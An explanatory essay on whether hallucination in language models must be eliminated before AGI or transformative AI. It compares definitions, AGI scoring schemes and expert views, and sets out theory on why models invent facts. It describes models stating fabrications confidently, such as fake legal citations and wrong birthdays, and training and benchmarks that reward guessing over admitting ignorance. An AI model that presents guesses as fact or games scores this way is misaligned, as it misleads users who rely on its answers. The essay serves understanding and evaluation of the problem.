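# Whether hallucination in language models must be eliminated before AI becomes powerful

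## What do "hallucination", "eliminating it" and "powerful AI" mean?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Typical examples are invented court rulings and references to articles that do not exist. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem widely known, and newer systems still hallucinate. Some researchers hold that developers must eliminate hallucination before AI can match humans or transform the economy, while others expect AI to become powerful while it still hallucinates. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "hallucination", "eliminate" and "powerful" in several senses.

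### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

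P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

After "The capital of France is", a language model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". After "My neighbour's birthday is", it spreads the probability over hundreds of dates but still draws one, and the output may not show that this date was less certain than "Paris". The importance of this procedure is easy to overstate, since human speakers also produce one word at a time, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

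Developers build a model in two stages. During pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. OpenAI notes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper, that no label at this stage marks a sentence as true or false. A base model only continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions of the same kind, because both patterns occur in its training text. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, on people's judgements of which answer is better, or on rewards for success at a task. This stage also affects how often the assistant abstains, or declines to answer.

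### Rival definitions of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from a Chinese company, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. Whether they were hallucinations depends on the definition used.

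Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Wrongly giving someone's birthday as 3 July counts, because 3 July could be somebody's birthday. An impossible date such as 45 July doesn't count, and a spelling mistake is a different kind of error. OpenAI's web article gives the same definition, but a few lines earlier it says a model hallucinates when it "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". The word "confidently" narrows the meaning considerably, as other researchers have noticed.

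An older definition, from research on machine translation and summarisation, counts output as hallucination if it strays from the source text, whether or not it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard wording: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic one adds something that can't be checked against the source, and it may be true. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. But one system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of an article on the London mayoral race that did not mention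 the year, as did the human summary. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept it.

Suppose the person asking about Kalai had pasted in a web page that gave his birthday as 3 July. Under the source-based definition, "3 July" would be a faithful answer, and the true autumn date would be an intrinsic hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of this kind, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is both correct and an intrinsic hallucination. If the pasted page had not given Kalai's birthday, any date would be an extrinsic hallucination, including the right one.

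The meaning of "extrinsic" changed once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) applies the term to statements that are false about the real world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the output with the training data and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, factuality. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers, late in 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data and so does not count as a hallucination. A wrong birthday for Kalai would not count either if the training data contained it.

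Drawing the line there is useful in practice because a model with outdated knowledge needs new information, while a model that invents an answer should decline to give one. But outsiders can rarely inspect a training corpus, so Bang and colleagues use questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models trained on, and questions about things that do not exist.

Other researchers look at how the model expresses a wrong answer. For Yona and colleagues, a bare "3 July" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July" is a hypothesis that the reader can accept or reject, although the date is equally wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also restrict the word to confident errors, because a flat assertion gives the reader no cue to check it. They call an answer confident if its wording contains no explicit expression of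 uncertainty. They then rephrase the question. If any version produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact and misapplied it. Otherwise, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible.

Kim and colleagues' audit found little agreement on what "hallucination" means. Of 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution with published hallucination rates, since rates from two papers may measure different things.

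A looser, informal definition of hallucination is any inference that the prompt doesn't support and the user didn't ask for. DeepSeek's dates qualify because the user asked for a date only if the model had it. If the user had asked for a short story whose hero has a birthday, 3 July would have been fine. Taking the request into account helps with fiction, but the definition is vague about what "supports" means, since most useful answers draw on facts from outside the prompt.

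*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single definition to cover the different uses of the term. It defines a hallucination as an output with at least one claim that is false in a chosen reference "world", which could be a document, a database or the actual world, with a rule for what prevails when sources conflict. In one example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering might not, because each assumes a different world and a rule for conflicts. The definition handles uncertainty less well than it handles sources and facts. The paper acknowledges that a statement that something is "likely true" falls outside the definition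 unless the model attaches a testable figure, such as 70%.

Everyday usage has meanwhile dropped most of these distinctions. In *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) agrees with Mike Caulfield, who writes on digital literacy, that the term "has become nearly worthless". Caulfield argues that it once meant claims with no basis in any known source, but that people now apply it to every error or imperfect summary. His example was wrong answers from Google's AI search that correctly summarised web pages containing misinformation. In December 2024, Willison had used the term for a similar error, in which Google's AI overview described a film called *Encanto 2* that existed only on a site for fan-made ideas. Readers objected that the model had summarised its source faithfully. He agreed, but still applied the term to Google's system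 as a whole because it had made untrue statements about the world.

The more broadly "hallucination" is defined, the harder it is to eliminate. If every mistake counts, eliminating hallucination means building an infallible system. In Caulfield's narrow sense, a system could be free of hallucination and still be wrong quite often.

### Four readings of "eliminate"

The strictest reading is that the model never makes a false statement. OpenAI denies that accuracy will ever reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. Yet the same article also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. These two positions are consistent, as results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, help to show:

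| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model scored no higher than the older one on this measure, but it made about a third as many errors. In the extreme case, which Kalai and colleagues mention, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Any sensible demand for elimination must therefore include the condition that the model remain useful.

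A weaker definition of eliminating hallucination is making no false statements on questions with a known answer. OpenAI shifts to this definition when it writes that some models come near 100% accuracy on simple tests and "thereby eliminate hallucinations". A developer may well achieve this on a fixed list of questions, but that would be little evidence of how the model answers other questions. "Known" is also ambiguous, since a fact may be known to a few specialists but absent from the model's training data.

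One could instead ask for an error rate below that of a human expert. This tolerates mistakes, but one must specify which expert, and whether the expert may look things up. A lower error rate also doesn't always make a model the safer choice. A tax adviser who gets one answer in fifty wrong may be safer than a model that gets one in a hundred wrong, if she can tell which of her answers need a second look.

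The last reading, no error without a sign of doubt, fits the definition of hallucination as confident error. It permits any number of wrong answers as long as the model flags them, but taken literally it is strict, because a single unflagged error violates it. A model could satisfy it by hedging every sentence, which would help nobody. Yona and colleagues propose instead that hedges should track the model's own uncertainty, and they accept that "honest mistakes", in which the model is confident and wrong, would remain. Their proposal would therefore not eliminate hallucination in this sense, even if it worked perfectly.

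A model that never made a false statement would also meet the other two demands, that it make no errors on questions with known answers and that it flag any errors it does make as doubtful. Meeting one of these two doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A model could get every known answer right but guess confidently about everything else, or it could flag all its errors but still make many on well-known facts.

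### AGI and transformative AI

"Powerful AI" covers two goals. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper states that this means human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that its measurements do not directly predict automation. Other people define AGI in economic terms. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites proposed thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10% growth in world GDP. These definitions bring AGI close to the second goal.

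That other goal is transformative AI, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. As the entry *Transformative AI* on the discussion site LessWrong explains, the term refers to effects on the world, whereas AGI refers to what a system can do. The bar is very high, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity. Suggested examples of AI that would meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar include systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious when such advances would add up to a second industrial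 revolution.

Either goal could be reached without the other. A system that matched an educated adult on every cognitive test would be AGI, but it would not be transformative if it cost more to run than the adult's salary or if regulators kept it out of most workplaces. Conversely, Open Philanthropy deliberately allowed for systems that are transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have". A system that designed new materials and wrote most of the world's software could reorganise industries even if it formed no lasting memories and could not follow a film. For AGI, hallucination is a gap in the system's profile of abilities, whereas for transformative AI it matters only to the extent that it limits the system's effects.

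### Prerequisite, part of the definition, or by-product

The statement that AI "has to" stop hallucinating can be a causal claim that nobody can build powerful AI without solving hallucination first. This is the prerequisite claim, and a single powerful system that still hallucinated would refute it.

The claim that hallucination must be eliminated can also be a claim about definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues list avoiding hallucination among the abilities that make up AGI, as part of retrieving long-term memories. A system that invents facts more freely than an educated adult therefore falls short of AGI as they define it, whatever else it can do. No experiment could refute this, so anyone who rejects it has to prefer another definition. The definition also doesn't imply that developers must fix hallucination before they work on anything else, or that a system with only this gap would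 have little effect on the world.

The by-product claim is that hallucination will fade as models become more capable. If that is right, hallucination might be gone by the time powerful AI arrives, just as the prerequisite claim predicts. The advice to researchers would be the opposite, however, since nobody would need to work on the problem separately. OpenAI rejects a simple version of the by-product claim, that better accuracy will eliminate hallucination. Its article adds that it can be easier for small models to identify what they can't answer. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. This is only an illustration, but it also raises a problem for the prerequisite claim. If ability and restraint can vary separately, we need an argument for why greater ability would require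 restraint first.

In the table, a claim is strong if a single powerful but fallible system could refute it, weak if it leaves considerable room for error, and trivial if it is true by definition.

| "Eliminate" means | Goal | Kind of claim | Claim of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement ever | AGI or transformative AI | Prerequisite | Strong: no human being meets this standard |
| No false statement where the answer is known | AGI or transformative AI | Prerequisite | Strong, but its content depends on the list of questions |
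| Error rate below a human expert's | Transformative AI | Prerequisite | Weak: some errors may remain |
| No error without a sign of doubt | AGI or transformative AI | Prerequisite | Strong if it covers every error, weak if it covers most |
| Error rate below a human expert's | AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Part of the definition | Trivial up to the level of a well-educated adult; unsupported beyond it |
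| Any of the above | AGI or transformative AI | By-product | None: elimination comes along with capability and is not a condition for it |

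## Who says hallucination must be solved first, and who says it need not be?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that hallucination is among the problems that "will also need to be resolved" to reach AGI. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years. On the other side, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that models may already hallucinate less than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think nobody can yet tell how much depends on fixing hallucination.

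### How the AGI score treats hallucination

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The score's structure comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental tests and which shaped most modern intelligence tests. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and retrieval from long-term memory. Six of the points for retrieval are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and the other four are for avoiding hallucination.

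Some of the sample questions rest on a false premise. One asks for the key strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa, so a good answer points this out, and a model that describes a winning strategy has hallucinated. Another asks about a famous line from Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, but John F. Kennedy gave that address. A different sample question asks for Hendrycks's birthday, much like the birthday question Kalai put to DeepSeek.

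A system earns the four points only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA without searching the web. So even Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask developers to eliminate hallucination entirely, since a system that invented answers to 4% of the questions would pass. A system that declined every question would also stay under the limit, but a grader could still fail it, because Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

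GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025, both got none of the four points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, at least six times the permitted rate. The total score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, with none of the gain on this item. This is only weak evidence against the by-product claim, because the item lists no partial credit. A model could give about two thirds fewer wrong answers, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did compared with o4-mini, and still not earn a point.

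Newer models may do better, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page in August 2026. Improvement isn't certain either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest factual accuracy the company had recorded but did worse on hallucination than other leading models.

### Does web search solve the problem or hide it?

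An obvious objection to this test is that it bars web search, the tool most people would use. With search, a chatbot can look up Napoleon's campaigns before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that search is a "capability contortion", meaning that developers use one of a system's strengths to make up for a serious weakness, which creates an illusion of general ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues think search hides two weaknesses. A model can't reliably recall the facts it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experience that it could update as it works. The missing memory worries them more. Suppose a law firm uses a model that looks up every case before citing it. Its citations may all be real, but it still won't remember why a partner rejected its draft last month unless someone has stored the exchange and the software finds it again. Hendrycks and colleagues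 accept that developers can adapt search to private documents, but they doubt that fetching entries from a database can replace a memory the model updates as it works.

This objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare a system's mind with a person's, since psychologists who test memory don't let people consult their notes. It is much weaker when applied to transformative AI, because an employer who needs the right case cares little whether the assistant remembered it or looked it up. The missing memory is also a separate problem from hallucination, because a model with no record of last month's exchange could say so.

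### Can other strengths make up for it?

Hallucination is worth four points, so a system that did everything else perfectly would score 96%. But a system that invents answers would probably lose points elsewhere too. For instance, a test of understanding long films includes a question about *Star Wars* that the film never answers, and the system has to recognise that.

A score of 96% is not strictly AGI, but people who use the score may not insist on the last few points. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote both the definition and the essay with Hiscott, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A system that failed the hallucination test outright could still clear his threshold, because the test counts for so little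 in a simple sum. Khoja isn't relying on this, since he expects ordinary engineering to fix hallucination.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the sum. They point out that a system could score 90% despite being unable to store long-term memories, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. They also concede that their weights are one choice among many.

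Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this concern into the formula. An ordinary average lets a strong ability offset a weak one. Fourati replaces it with a generalised mean of the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The number p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lowers the result even more when some scores are low. A single zero would reduce the geometric or harmonic mean to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number.

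Fourati applies the same idea within each ability. GPT-5 received about 67% of the available credit for fluency and none for avoiding hallucination. A weighted average of the two gives it 40% for retrieval, but a weighted geometric mean gives it 0.3%. On this stricter view, a model that recalls things fluently but can't be trusted about any of them has almost no ability to retrieve knowledge.

How much this matters to the total is easiest to see for a system that is perfect except that it fails the hallucination test. Its retrieval score is 60% with a weighted average and about 0.4% with a weighted geometric mean. Fourati's formula then gives these totals:

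| Mean taken over the ten abilities | Total if retrieval scores 60% | Total if retrieval scores 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 96% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 95% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | 94% | 4% |

With retrieval at 60%, even the harmonic mean lowers the total by only two points more than the average does. The total collapses only if fluency can't offset hallucination within retrieval and the other nine abilities can't offset retrieval. Fourati's own headline figure averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1 but keeps the simple sums within each ability, so fluency can still offset hallucination. On that measure GPT-5 drops to 24%, from the 58% that Fourati takes as its ordinary average. The drop comes mainly from the zero for storing new memories, and hallucination contributes little.

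The collapse is also partly due to the test's pass/fail threshold. If the system that is otherwise perfect hallucinates on 4% of the SimpleQA questions, it passes and scores 100%. At 6% it fails, gets a zero for the item, and falls to 58% overall if geometric means are used throughout. Two more errors per hundred questions can hardly make that much difference to the system's intelligence. The 58% is also arbitrary, since it depends on the tiny number used in place of zero.

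So the arithmetic can't settle whether avoiding hallucination is necessary for AGI. That depends on whether strengths may offset weaknesses. Fourati argues that they shouldn't, because human abilities depend on one another and extreme imbalance in people goes with impairment. This is a good reason to distrust the simple sum, but it is evidence about people, and an AI system may not need the same balance. Fourati adds that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the overall scores and the ARC-AGI-2 results measure different things and there is no reason they should agree.

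### The argument from reliability

Marcus argues that unreliable AI won't change the economy. In an interview with The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (May 2025), he dismisses the fear that generative AI will wipe out office jobs, because in too many of them "getting the right answer actually matters". If he is right, a system that makes things up can assist an accountant or a lawyer but can't replace one, however fluent it becomes.

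Marcus doesn't expect developers to fix hallucination by refining current language models. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules of logic, and he complains that the industry's bet on language models leaves other approaches short of money. He thinks this will delay AI that can help with much more than coding. He was still making much the same case in December 2025, when, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that language models are useful but will probably never deliver the revolution that developers promised, although AGI could.

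Marcus also rejects the defence that people make mistakes too. In *Humans versus Machines*, he tells readers not to console themselves with errors that look superficially human "if you aspire to AGI". His essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, gives an idea of the standard he has in mind. It discusses a study by Apple researchers that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus reports that Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version, while a program that a first-year student could write solves either without trouble.

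Solving the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs takes 127 moves, and plenty of people would make a mistake. Marcus is therefore asking for more than human reliability, at least on tasks where ordinary software already provides it. That is a reasonable demand, but it goes beyond the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues give in a paper Marcus signed. The puzzle is also evidence about reliability in general rather than hallucination in particular. A wrong move is an error of execution, whereas an invented court case is a false claim about the world, and fixing one need not fix the other. The models Apple tested are also well over a year old.

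A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists reliability among six problems that researchers must solve, along with continual learning and learning from video. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. For reliability, this is hard to reconcile with the fall in wrong answers on SimpleQA, unless a model gets no credit for abstaining. A more careful version of the argument is that reliability has improved but must improve far more for long tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has made this argument mathematically, reasoning that a small chance of error at every step adds up over a long answer.

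### The case that it need not be solved first

At a press briefing during Anthropic's first developer event, in San Francisco in May 2025, Amodei claimed that current models hallucinate at a lower rate than people. Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, reports this claim within a wider discussion of AGI. Amodei repeated the claim at a technology fair in Paris. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) adds that he was talking about well-defined factual questions. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* paraphrases him as also saying that hallucination is no obstacle to AGI.

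The argument in these remarks is that we regard people as generally intelligent even though they misremember and invent things, so it would be odd to deny models that status for the same errors if they make them less often. This is a good argument against anyone who demands that a model never make a false statement, but a weaker one against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose pass mark allows some errors.

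Amodei's factual premise is also in dispute. Five months later, Khoja and Hiscott wrote that Anthropic's Claude models had not yet matched human rates of confabulation on SimpleQA, though they were getting close. Both statements could be true, since they may refer to different kinds of question. But Amodei has a commercial interest in the flattering comparison, and Novyny.LIVE notes that it is hard to confirm.

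Even a lower error rate might not be enough. Amodei granted that models make things up in unexpected ways, but offices have built their routines around the mistakes people usually make. An accounts department checks for mistyped figures, for example, but may have no routine for catching a supplier that doesn't exist.

Other heads of AI laboratories have named different obstacles. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI but said it was still "missing something quite important". *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) gives the example that the model can't continue learning after its release. Khoja and Hiscott report that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, singled out memory in the same month. Neither was denying that hallucination matters, but if they saw it as the main obstacle, one would expect them to have mentioned it first.

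A more practical version of the case sets AGI aside and looks at what people can already do with fallible systems. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee named Sanders argues that people should be using generative AI twice as much as they do. He accepts that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may hallucinate more than ordinary chatbots. He says this is because they keep guessing until they reach a satisfactory answer and so take "more swings at the plate". More attempts clearly help when the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, as a programmer often can by running the code. A patient who asks about a drug may be unable to tell, so extra guesses may only add to the risk.

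Hendrycks and colleagues make the most useful concession to this side. They write that some strategically important kinds of AI "can arrive before or after AGI". One is an AI that can plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Another is what they call recursive AI, which could do all the work of AI research without human help and so produce much more capable successors. Such a system might confidently describe a historical event that never happened and still change the world. Their definition doesn't rule out a system that does its job while hallucinating freely, though they don't claim that one could.

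The argument over definitions has become more heated since then. On 6 September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already objected to an earlier claim of this sort, arguing that high benchmark scores do not prove flexibility in the real world.

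The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, with reservations. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by whether the model can learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. These criteria don't include a low rate of hallucination, although Forrester does require a first-stage AGI to identify gaps in its own knowledge. As evidence, Forrester cites the new software that Astra wrote for itself while playing unfamiliar games. This is impressive, but a player soon finds out when it is losing a game, while a model gets no comparable feedback when it gives someone the wrong birthday.

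### The last missing piece, or years of delay

Yudkowsky and Soares address the question in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have a stake in the answer, because readers who think hallucination proves AI is weak will find their warnings less urgent. They agree that hallucination limits what present systems can do. Building a moon rocket, they write, takes long chains of thought with very few errors, and a system that makes things up without noticing, or without caring, isn't reliable enough for major scientific breakthroughs.

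This sounds like the prerequisite claim, and for that kind of work it nearly is. But they conclude that reliability problems might hold AI back for years, or might be "the last piece of the puzzle", in which case AI would cross a critical threshold as soon as someone had the right idea. They say they don't know which. The second possibility makes the prerequisite claim less reassuring. If hallucination is the only thing keeping a system from being dangerous, the claim is true, but a single research result could remove that protection.

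They also don't think the effort going into the problem shows how hard it is. A cure would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, so someone may find it soon. But the problem remains after several years of such attention, so it may just as easily be hard to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to decide between these readings, because they expect someone to build more reliable AI eventually, either by adjusting language models or by replacing them with a new design. Their argument is about what happens after that, so a delay of some years wouldn't change it, though it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to work on in the meantime.

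## Why do language models make things up?

Language models might invent answers because they lack an ability or because training rewards guessing. Evidence supports both explanations, but for different kinds of error. Supplying a missing ability would make models more capable, and powerful AI might have to wait for that. Where training rewards guessing, developers could remove much of the problem by changing what they reward, and the resulting model might be no more capable than before.

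### Imitating confident text

Yudkowsky and Soares explain hallucination with the example of a legal brief. Real briefs cite precedents, so a base model imitating a brief will cite some too. Their sample of genuine legal writing applies a balancing test and cites two real cases, Jones v. Parmley and Thomas v. Roach. Their sample of what a model might write applies the same test in the same style, but the case it cites, Carson v. Haddonfield, is fictitious. The citation gives a volume, page, court and year for a ruling on officers who pepper-sprayed jaywalkers.

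A model generates such a citation one token at a time. In a legal brief, the word "See" usually comes before a case name, so a model that hasn't learned the relevant precedent still assigns most of its probability to case names, spread thinly across many of them. Once the model has sampled a name, the most likely continuation is a volume number, then a page, a court and a year. An admission of ignorance is unlikely at every step because lawyers don't write one in the middle of a citation.

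Telling the model to say "I don't know" when necessary may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares say the model then writes like a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the precedent, so it has no reason to say "I don't know."

They argue that training on text prediction reinforces a paragraph with a fake citation more strongly than it reinforces "I don't know", whatever mechanisms this creates inside the model. They don't claim that the model wants to sound like a lawyer, and they accept that later training could in theory fix the problem. The example helps explain why a base model would invent a precedent, but not how often this should happen or for which facts.

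### Facts without a pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a well-calibrated model will hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. For generated text, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group as a whole is as common in its output as in the source of its training data.

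The result depends on the "missing mass", which is the share of that source made up of statements the training data happened to leave out. In simplified form:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a correction

A calibrated model has to assign some probability to statements that aren't in its training data, roughly as much as they have in the source of that data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

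As Das and Srivastava (2026) set out in *Innovation*, this reasoning requires that true statements be rare among all possible statements and that every unseen statement be equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it never saw.

Das and Srivastava also ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same two assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. Discoveries are by definition outside the training data, but the theorem assumes there is no reason to prefer one such statement over countless others. A scientist has reasons to prefer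 her new hypothesis, so the result may not apply to a system that makes discoveries as she does.

### Generating compared with classifying

Kalai and colleagues generalised the result in 2025 by relating text generation to a simpler task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. In this "Is-It-Valid" test, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. One counts it as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

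err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them.

Suppose a model generates statements about the birthdays of 100 people, each person equally often. It has learned 80 of the birthdays. It has no information about the other 20, so it spreads its probability for each of them evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 wrong ones. Each date for an unknown person gets a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model accepts the 80 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else. It thus wrongly rejects 20% of the valid statements,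 which make up half the test, and err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give the 80 accepted statements a total of 80%, so δ is zero. The inequality gives

err ≥ 2 × 10% − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The model's true error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, shows that the inequality holds even for a model that always answers "I don't know". Such a model makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, rescaling that total would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less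 so afterwards, which fits this account. The argument therefore applies to base models, but not necessarily to the assistants that developers make from them.

To estimate how many birthdays a model will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in an archive concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about a fifth of any further mentions would probably concern people whose birthday isn't in the archive at all. A base model trained on that archive should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model may still remember the birthdays it read only once, which are used here just to estimate how many are missing.

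For a perfectly calibrated model trained on N examples, the exact theorem subtracts two amounts from that floor: about half a percentage point because a guess may be right, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N because the archive is only a sample. The 20% floor falls to about 8% with a million examples, but only to about 18% with a hundred million.

Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The task is hard partly because models receive words as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. A model can avoid this problem by writing the letters out, but reasoning can't supply a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

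### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

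When wrong answers lose no points, even a poor guess is worth making. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The guessing model ranks higher, with 70 points to 60, even though it gave 30 wrong answers.

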